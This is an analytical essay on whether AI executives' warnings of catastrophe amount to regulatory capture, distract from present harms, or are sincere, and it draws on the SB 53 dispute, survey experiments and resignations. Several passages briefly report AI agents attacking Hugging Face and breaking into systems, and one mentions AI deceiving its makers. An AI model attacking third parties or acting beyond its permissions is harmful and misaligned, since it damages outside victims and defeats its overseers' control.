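In July Andreessen added on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", in which nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". His firm declined to give examples when a reporter asked which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*).

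The comparison with bootleggers is a little unfair to the AI companies, because a company that asks for regulation will have to obey it. Sunday closing laws were no burden to bootleggers, who were ignoring the law anyway. An AI company is more like the owner of a licensed bar who wants the police to shut the unlicensed ones. The owner may well profit, but he has to pay for his own licence first.

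Andreessen also counted salaried AI safety researchers as bootleggers, because people pay them to be worried. By that test he was a bootlegger too, since he invested in start-ups and sat on Meta's board. But he conceded that attacking people's motives "isn't sufficient" and that their arguments deserve an answer.

In an October 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to hold back open-source AI because they did not want to compete with it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He expected this fear to lead to a licensing law, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He did support what he called thoughtful regulation. Business Insider summarised his charge more bluntly, writing that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks.

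On X that same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. Meta let anyone download its models for free, so a licensing law could have hurt the company badly.

### Altman's licensing proposal

The critics of 2023 could cite an actual proposal. On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could take the licence away and would make sure developers met safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

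Licensing is the kind of rule that Stigler thought industries wanted most, because it lets a regulator decide who may compete. Altman's version would have exempted weaker models, so most start-ups could have carried on as before, but any company that tried to catch up with OpenAI would have needed the agency's permission. A regulator that wanted to be able to revoke licences would also have had good reason to refuse them to open-source developers, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Ng's concern about the effects of licensing was therefore reasonable.

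The proposal is much weaker evidence of why Altman warned about AI. Someone who honestly believed that models above a certain capability could cause a disaster would also want the government to license them. The hearing also doesn't look much like an attempt to frighten senators into passing a law. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal, not Altman, brought up human extinction. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked whether he had been thinking of jobs. Altman gave an optimistic answer about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without explaining how. If he wanted to use extinction to sell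 a licensing law, he passed up an excellent opportunity. Two weeks later, however, he signed the extinction statement.

The large companies also disagreed about what to ask for, which counts against the idea that they were acting as a cartel. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Altman said he too opposed regulatory capture, but Fortune (2023) noted that he still recommended licences. His best defence is the capability threshold, because it would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else.

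### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks was a venture capitalist who had made much of his fortune from technology companies.

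Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Much of the dispute concerned SB 53, a new California law that Anthropic had supported and that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. Amodei wrote that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of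 them were its customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 damages start-ups, as the $5 million example shows, though KQED reports that the law's whistleblower protections cover AI companies of any size. The point about customers is weaker because Amodei's statement didn't distinguish start-ups that build products on Claude, which are good for Anthropic, from those that train their own models, which compete with it.

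Sacks had blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws, so pointing to an exemption in one of them doesn't answer his complaint. If other states passed different laws without exemptions, a start-up might have to obey all of them. Amodei said that he would rather have a single national standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

In an interview with KQED a month earlier, Amodei had said that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". He also said that Anthropic was already doing the safety testing and disclosure that SB 53 would require. A critic could reply that Anthropic was therefore backing a standard that would cost it nothing. But the exemption meant that any new costs would fall mainly on other large developers, and a few million dollars a year would be a small expense for Google.

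### Which rules do the companies want?

The accusation of regulatory capture covers three different claims about what the companies want. One is that they want strict rules, such as licences, that only they can afford to follow. Andreessen and Ng allege this, and Sacks's complaint about damage to start-ups falls under the same claim.

Another version of this view is that the companies want weak rules and hope to write them. On this account, public alarm makes some kind of law likely, and legislators then ask the companies that raised the alarm for help. A critic could point to SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as a flexible framework with requirements that companies can fill in as they work out good practice, and a California Assembly committee analysis calls its approach "very light-touch". Amodei thought the previous year's bill, which the governor vetoed, was too rigid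 about tests that would quickly go out of date. He may be right, but a company that disliked being tested could make the same objection.

The companies may instead want no rules at all. An executive can sound responsible by calling for regulation in general, and then find fault with every bill. Warning about a danger to all humanity may even help, because the executive can argue that only a worldwide agreement would work, and such an agreement may never come.

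These aims would lead a company to lobby in different ways:

| | If it wants strict rules that shut out rivals | If it wants weak rules that it writes itself | If it wants no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licences, or official approval before release** | Asks for them, and still supports them once they are in a bill | Offers to publish its own safety policy instead | Opposes them |
| **Exemptions for small companies and open-source models** | Resists them, or tries to set the threshold low | Has little reason to object | Accepts them only to shrink a bill it can't stop |
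| **Outside audits and large fines** | Accepts them as costs that rivals can't bear | Works to remove or soften them | Opposes the whole bill |
| **State laws** | Supports the strict ones | Wants a mild federal law to override them | Wants Congress to block them and put nothing in their place |
| **A law that has passed** | Defends it against repeal | Defends it against stricter amendments | Seeks its repeal |

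A company's lobbying can't fit all three columns at once. Rules that shut out rivals have to be expensive to comply with, and weak rules usually aren't. A critic can't consistently say that SB 53 is weak and that it is shutting out Anthropic's competitors. A company that quietly works to defeat a licensing bill is not counting on licences to protect it.

A law that required what a large company already does could be weak for that company but strict for its rivals. Complying would cost the company nothing and its rivals a great deal. But the law could shut out small rivals only if it applied to them, so a company with this plan should oppose exemptions for them.

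The companies may also differ from each other, or change their positions over time. OpenAI could have wanted licensing in 2023, when it was well ahead, and regretted the idea once it had more to lose from a strict regulator. A fair test therefore has to cover one company over a particular period, and should include the trade associations and political groups it funds, since they can oppose a bill that the company praises in public.

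Critics also have to choose which version of the claim they are making before they look at a company's record. If they treat support for a strict bill as proof that the company wants to shut out rivals, support for a mild bill as proof that it wants to write its own rules, and opposition as proof that it wants no rules, then nothing the company does could count in its favour.

Even a successful prediction may not reveal the motive, because people who really fear AI would also want licences and audits. They would differ from a would-be monopolist mainly over exemptions. They should be happy to exempt weak models, which can't cause a catastrophe, but uneasy about exempting a small company with a powerful model. SB 53's revenue threshold therefore fits neither theory well. A company trying to shut out start-ups would not have proposed it, and a company that cared only about preventing catastrophe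 might have preferred a law without it.

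## The view that warnings distract from present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now, so AI companies can also gain by facing fewer laws, lawsuits and news stories about that harm. They could gain in this way even if the warnings were sincere, impressed no investors and led to no law that hurt a rival. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

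### The harms the critics mean

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former Google employee who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this case in 2023. Three days after the open letter that asked for a moratorium on stronger AI, she and three of her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Their examples of people harmed included immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what the models produce.

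They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They thought stories about "powerful digital minds" misplaced the blame, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a Pentagon contract. When Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, she told Fast Company that his alarm distracted from more pressing threats. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, a commentary on another of her interviews, describes her view that the warnings concern harm that might one day reach the powerful, when marginalised people are already suffering harm. At the Futurist Summit she accused the industry's side of running a media campaign to replace concern about social harms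 with "religious sci-fi fantasies". In October 2026, El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* reported that she still questioned the apocalyptic predictions and was warning about negligent use of AI.

Lennard added data centres and AI in warfare to the critics' list of present harms, and found it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading across party lines. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that people who overstate AI's abilities have encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready. On that view, warnings could cause harm as well as distract from it, because a doctor who has heard that AI is nearly superhuman may trust a wrong answer. However, a warning that AI may deceive its own makers gives doctors a reason to check its answers.

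The journal *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price, who criticises the editorial, quotes it at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). By his account, the editorial compared the alarm to a magician's sleight of hand and said that the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also expressed concern that the idea would push countries into an AI arms race and leave a small group of technologists in charge of the discussion.

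### How a company would gain

Victims of present harms can sue, often under existing laws. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of copyright lawsuits against AI developers at nearly 30. Nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. Gebru made this point in an October 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, published as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*. She said that industry leaders were selling their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and were lobbying for self-regulation so that courts would not hold them "liable through existing laws".

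Remedies for present harms would also be more expensive for the company. Publishing its training data, for example, could give evidence to every artist with a claim against it. Addressing worries about superintelligence requires research on controlling AI models, which the company has reason to do anyway because customers prefer controllable models. The company's engineers are also the obvious experts on a machine that doesn't exist yet, whereas a worker who has lost a job to software knows things about that harm that the engineers don't.

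Even a temporary distraction can save a developer money. Suppose a law on training data would cost a developer $500 million a year. If debate about superintelligence delays the law by two years, the developer saves $1 billion. It loses that advantage if the debate also leads to a law on catastrophic risk that costs it more than $1 billion.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, expects warnings of catastrophe to lead to misdirected money and regulatory capture, and also to make the public passive and willing to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. This last effect would benefit companies more subtly, because a company that says it is racing to build safe superintelligence before someone reckless does can present a polluting data centre as a small sacrifice.

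In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru described a similar message. She said the executives promise utopia if "we, the good guys" control the machine, and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had become louder because they wanted to sell shares and win defence contracts, and added that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. These two claims fit together awkwardly, because if warnings count as evidence of self-interest whether the companies sell shares or hold off, we can't infer much about their motives from their plans.

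### From doubt to alarm

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, places the warnings in the history of corporate public relations. Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. In a March 2026 court case about addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing that the evidence against their products was too weak.

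Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a "radically new" way to respond to evidence of present harm. In his account, they flood the debate with warnings about harm that might happen later instead of disputing the evidence, which makes discrimination or deepfakes look minor. They then present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He notes that even the nuclear industry, whose product really can cause a disaster, always played the danger down.

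His best evidence is a change in what officials wrote and said. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and she has since pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

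But ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it gave officials their own reasons to reconsider what AI might do. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules on present uses such as hiring and policing. If the warnings were meant to stop that law, they failed, though they may have helped to weaken it afterwards.

Kayser-Bril is less convincing about the March 2023 letter, which he treats as a possible diversion by executives. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published it, and more than 2,000 people signed it, including the academic Yoshua Bengio. Kayser-Bril also claims that Elon Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted a high-speed capsule system called the hyperloop to stop a planned Californian railway, but California began building the railway in 2015.

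He writes that the executives probably noticed how powerful the story was and used it; he doesn't think they agreed on this in a secret meeting. An executive asked a hard question about bias could change the subject to superintelligence, though Altman made little use of the threat of extinction at his Senate hearing in 2023.

### The argument in premises

Most versions of the distraction argument come from interviews and opinion pieces, which seldom spell out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to supply the missing steps. Their version runs as follows:

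1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their proposed laws on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today.

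The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harm AI does today. It follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of both premises. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter provoked Gebru's reply, so the paper partly defends his employer's work.

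Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find "no evidence" that talk of extinction caused the rise. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rapid progress that followed made people worry. This is a good objection to Nature's confident claim that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment. It doesn't show that the warnings had no effect, because they didn't test for one. ChatGPT could have caused most of the increase and the warnings a little of it, and even a small part of $25 billion is a lot of money. Their argument that more investment wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms is stronger.

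On the executives' dominance, they point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. But the signatures don't show whom legislators listen to. They also argue that executives already dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. That suggests AI executives would have been influential even without talking about extinction. The comparison doesn't rebut Kayser-Bril, who agrees that other industries played down their risks but claims that the AI industry found something better.

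Swoboda and colleagues offer thin evidence on how companies frame the discussion. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that Google responds to a present harm when it becomes a public embarrassment, which few critics would deny. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, and infer that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. But a company might well silence its staff while its chief executive warns about the distant future, because it then controls which dangers the public hears about.

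Swoboda and colleagues argue that legislators still care about present harms, noting that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That evidence is now out of date, because Newsom signed SB 53, which does deal with catastrophic risk, in 2025. He also signed a law on companion chatbots the following month, so California was evidently able to address both subjects. An international summit has less time to cover both. Swoboda and colleagues admit that Britain's November 2023 summit emphasised existential risk, and think this was natural for an international meeting. The summit is still probably the clearest case of future harms taking up space on an official agenda that might have gone to present harms.

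Their reply to the second premise is that attention is "not always zero-sum", so people who start to worry about extinction may worry more about bias too. They rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown. But interest in AI as a whole grew after ChatGPT, so if attention to present harms only held steady, its share of the total shrank. To measure distraction, researchers would need to estimate how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings, which the search and funding trends don't show.

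The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about biased software may want companies to remove prejudice from their training data, which might do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

### Can people worry about both?

Defenders of the warnings often reply that society should deal with both kinds of harm. When the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, its director, Dan Hendrycks, said it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to prioritise them exclusively, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could also help prevent extinction.

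Price goes further and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For a technology that could kill everyone, he suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude limit. He thinks Nature's editors were close to reckless to dismiss the danger from AI, because they couldn't have known it was that small.

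This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the subject dropped, but it doesn't answer the distraction argument, because a danger that deserves attention can still take it away from something else. Price accepts that time and money are limited and recommends that researchers work on short-term and long-term risks together.

Events have also blurred the line between present and speculative harms. In November 2025 El Louadi classed harms such as job losses and bias as observable, and the misalignment of superintelligent AI as speculative, with the note "None observed". Eight months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an identifiable victim of misbehaving AI. Gebru and colleagues wanted a rule in 2023 that would make builders responsible for what their systems do, and it would cover such an attack.

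### An experiment with 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in all. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

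They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

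In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

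| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
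| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven such ratings in the table rose instead, though mostly by amounts that chance could explain.

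The exception is the impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 didn't reproduce the fall. Its estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.29 (calculated from the uncorrected p-value of 0.45), which is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and participants there rated one statement per category instead of all of them, but nobody knows whether either difference explains the gap.

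In Study 3, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. Human extinction would surely be worse than biased hiring, so many participants may not have been picturing extinction when they answered.

### What the experiment leaves open

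Hoes and Gilardi give strong reason to doubt that a few alarming headlines stop ordinary readers from caring about bias or job losses. But people can rate every harm highly, while a legislator with time for one bill, an editor with one front page, or a foundation with one grant has to choose. Studies 1 and 2 also asked participants to rank outcomes and say whether they would support a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the paper's main test of distraction relies on the ratings.

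A related problem is that the control group read no headlines. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about deepfakes, but the experiment can't detect any harm from the missing article because its extinction headlines didn't replace any others.

Participants also read the headlines only once and answered soon afterwards. Three years of such stories might affect them more, or might bore them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer exposure, a talk and debate at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The median estimate after the event was 70%. Only 89 people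 completed both surveys, all of them had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book. The results show that longer exposure can change newcomers' minds about catastrophe, but the surveys didn't ask about present harms, so they don't show that it distracts people from those harms.

Before autumn 2026, the warnings may have had too little influence to crowd out much else in the press. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the mainstream had "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy" until Coxon's resignation brought it to the centre of the conversation (*The AI safety vibe shift*, 2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls the extinction statement the most successful attempt to get the public's attention, yet finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. Warnings that few people took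 seriously can't have distracted the public much, but they also seem to have done little to build support for regulation.

Research priorities fit the distraction argument better. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and largely left research on ethics and bias to academics. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion, or the use of AI in medicine and finance.

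But the figure for the universities was only 6%, and they had no products to protect. Strauss and colleagues give an explanation that would apply to both groups. The companies have commercial reasons not to publicise problems with products they are selling, and they keep the data that outsiders would need to study those problems. This would be true even if nobody had ever warned of extinction. Much of what the study counts as alignment research is ordinary work on making a chatbot follow instructions, so its growth doesn't show that fear of catastrophe came to dominate the laboratories' work.

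### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Executives' warnings can be an effective distraction only if people believe them. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the raw data from an experiment that compared sources of information about AI risk. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at an imitation post from the social network Weibo that described a risk of AI. The post appeared to come from an AI company, scientists, a government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system, and the risk was either visible or invisible. Participants reported how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI. They also reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post.

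The experiment had about 106 people for each source, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences between companies and scientists, around 0.4 standard deviations or more. It measured trust and fear but didn't test whether a company's warning made people care less about other harms.

American focus groups suggest that executives' warnings persuade only some people. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script told people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced this argument with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and the new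 script worked much better. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

Engagious published no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the improvement may not have come entirely from dropping the executives. The most effective script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to Hugging Face, and only then raised catastrophe. In July the participants had supported the six safety policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

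## The view that warnings are sincere and cost the companies money

Many people who work on AI safety think that the people giving the warnings are frightened, and that their employers would make more money if these people kept quiet. A company whose staff say its technology may kill everyone can expect resignations and hostile bills from legislators, and if it acts on its own warnings it also delays its products. Critics who call the warnings advertising, lobbying or distraction all think instead that the companies benefit from them.

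### Fear outside the companies

The fear of AI catastrophe is older than the main frontier AI companies. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing arguments about the dangers of superhuman AI well before DeepMind, the oldest of the three main frontier developers, opened in 2010. The remark about humanity's continued existence that Senator Blumenthal read out in 2023 came from a blog post Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began.

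Altman's post came only ten months before OpenAI's founding, however, and he spent part of that year setting up the non-profit. Its stated purpose was to make AI less dangerous, and it needed donors and researchers who already worried about the danger. His post is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's early work on AI risk, which came five years before Anthropic.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better examples, because neither runs a company that sells AI models. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that today's systems depend on, and both signed the extinction statement. Bengio had stayed in academia. Hinton resigned from Google after a decade there so he could speak freely, which suggests he didn't expect his warnings to help his employer.

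Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, thinks the fear is ridiculous. In a September 2026 post quoted by Slashdot, he recalled Amodei's concern about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 and wrote, "I made fun of them then". LeCun worked for Meta for years, and Meta had reason to welcome his opinion, but he wrote this after leaving. Experts of similar standing evidently disagree about the danger for reasons other than their employers' interests, so we can't tell from their reputations whether the fear is justified.

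### What some employees gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although TIME reports that this put about $2 million of his shares at risk. Kokotajlo wrote soon afterwards that the shares probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing the shares would have left the family with at most about $350,000.

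It is less clear that he lost the money. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, which are shares an employee has already earned, and never would. If the company kept that promise, Kokotajlo kept his shares. But Altman made the promise after Kokotajlo had refused to sign. The refusal is evidence of Kokotajlo's sincerity because he expected it to lose him most of his family's wealth.

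Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was smaller, or at least harder to value, because his Anthropic shares had not yet vested. The OpenAI shares he kept would gain value if alarming talk about AI attracted investors. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably kept their shares. Kokotajlo and Coxon are therefore unusual even among those who quit.

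Some resignations also have little to do with extinction. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public farewells, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". But Sharma was worried about several connected crises, and the others had various reasons for leaving, so not all four departures are evidence that AI is dangerous.

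Giving up money is better evidence of belief than talking, because a person who was pretending would rarely do it. Kokotajlo's choice is strong evidence that he was sincere, and weaker evidence that colleagues who told him they agreed were sincere too. It is hardly evidence at all about a chief executive whose stake in the company has grown, since a cynical executive could employ hundreds of sincerely frightened researchers.

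### The companies that don't warn

If warning of catastrophe helped sell AI, more technology leaders would probably have done it. By the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only head of one of the largest technology companies who had said outright that AI might end humanity. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023, Apple's Tim Cook avoided an American television interviewer's question about extinction and called for regulation.

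Meta's Mark Zuckerberg went further and tried to persuade Musk to tone down his talk about AI. The journalist Cade Metz writes in his book *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help make the case. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that "companies like Facebook would do the world harm". This is good evidence that at least one powerful executive thought, in private, that the warnings were bad for business. But the meeting took place before anyone was selling chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what the warnings were worth after 2022.

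Several leaders had changed their tone by September 2026, mostly towards caution. The table draws on Slashdot's collection for their statements, and on *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) for Huang's.

| Leader | Before 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed the extinction statement in May 2023; said later that year that he didn't think people would go extinct | Said the public was "right to be afraid" of AI |
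| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the statement; published a long essay on AI's benefits in October 2024 | Asked the industry to slow down |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the statement | Wrote that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Signed the March 2023 letter asking for a moratorium; founded xAI the same year | Wrote "Dario is right" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving | Backed wider outside testing in an internal memo, and warned that companies must take time to make AI safe |
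| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Said in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" | Put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero |

Nadella's change is the most informative, because he had no earlier warnings to stay consistent with. But he asked for testing and care, and someone could want both without thinking extinction at all likely. Musk's support is harder to interpret, because he had warned about AI for more than a decade but had also sued OpenAI. In April 2025 the company countersued, claiming that he had tried "nonstop" to slow its business for his own benefit (Fortune, 2025).

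Huang became the best-known opponent of the warnings. He told CBS that predictions of extinction within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He also said that AI leaders "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). President Trump took Huang's side, phoning him on stage at a conference to call the growing concern about AI a "hoax".

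In August Huang had said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and Dina presents his later estimate of zero as a reversal. The statements are compatible because a laboratory that has lost control of its software should slow down even if nobody is going to die. Huang's estimate also covers only the years to 2030, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% extends to 2036. Huang does take lesser dangers seriously. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that by October Nvidia was working to prevent more break-ins by AI agents.

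### Do different companies gain from different messages?

The comparison between companies is weaker than it looks because they sell different things. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so a slowdown in training could reduce its sales directly. Meta gave its models away, and a licensing law could have stopped it from doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic were asking investors to pay for profits many years away, and might have gained from a frightening story that would have hurt Nvidia or Meta. Nvidia's and Meta's silence shows that alarm does not help every technology company, but few critics have claimed that it does.

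A fairer comparison would use companies with similar products. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek both make language models, and neither has warned of extinction as OpenAI and Anthropic have. But both let people download their models, so they too would have had reason to fear a licensing law. It is hard to find a company that resembles Anthropic in everything except its opinion of the danger.

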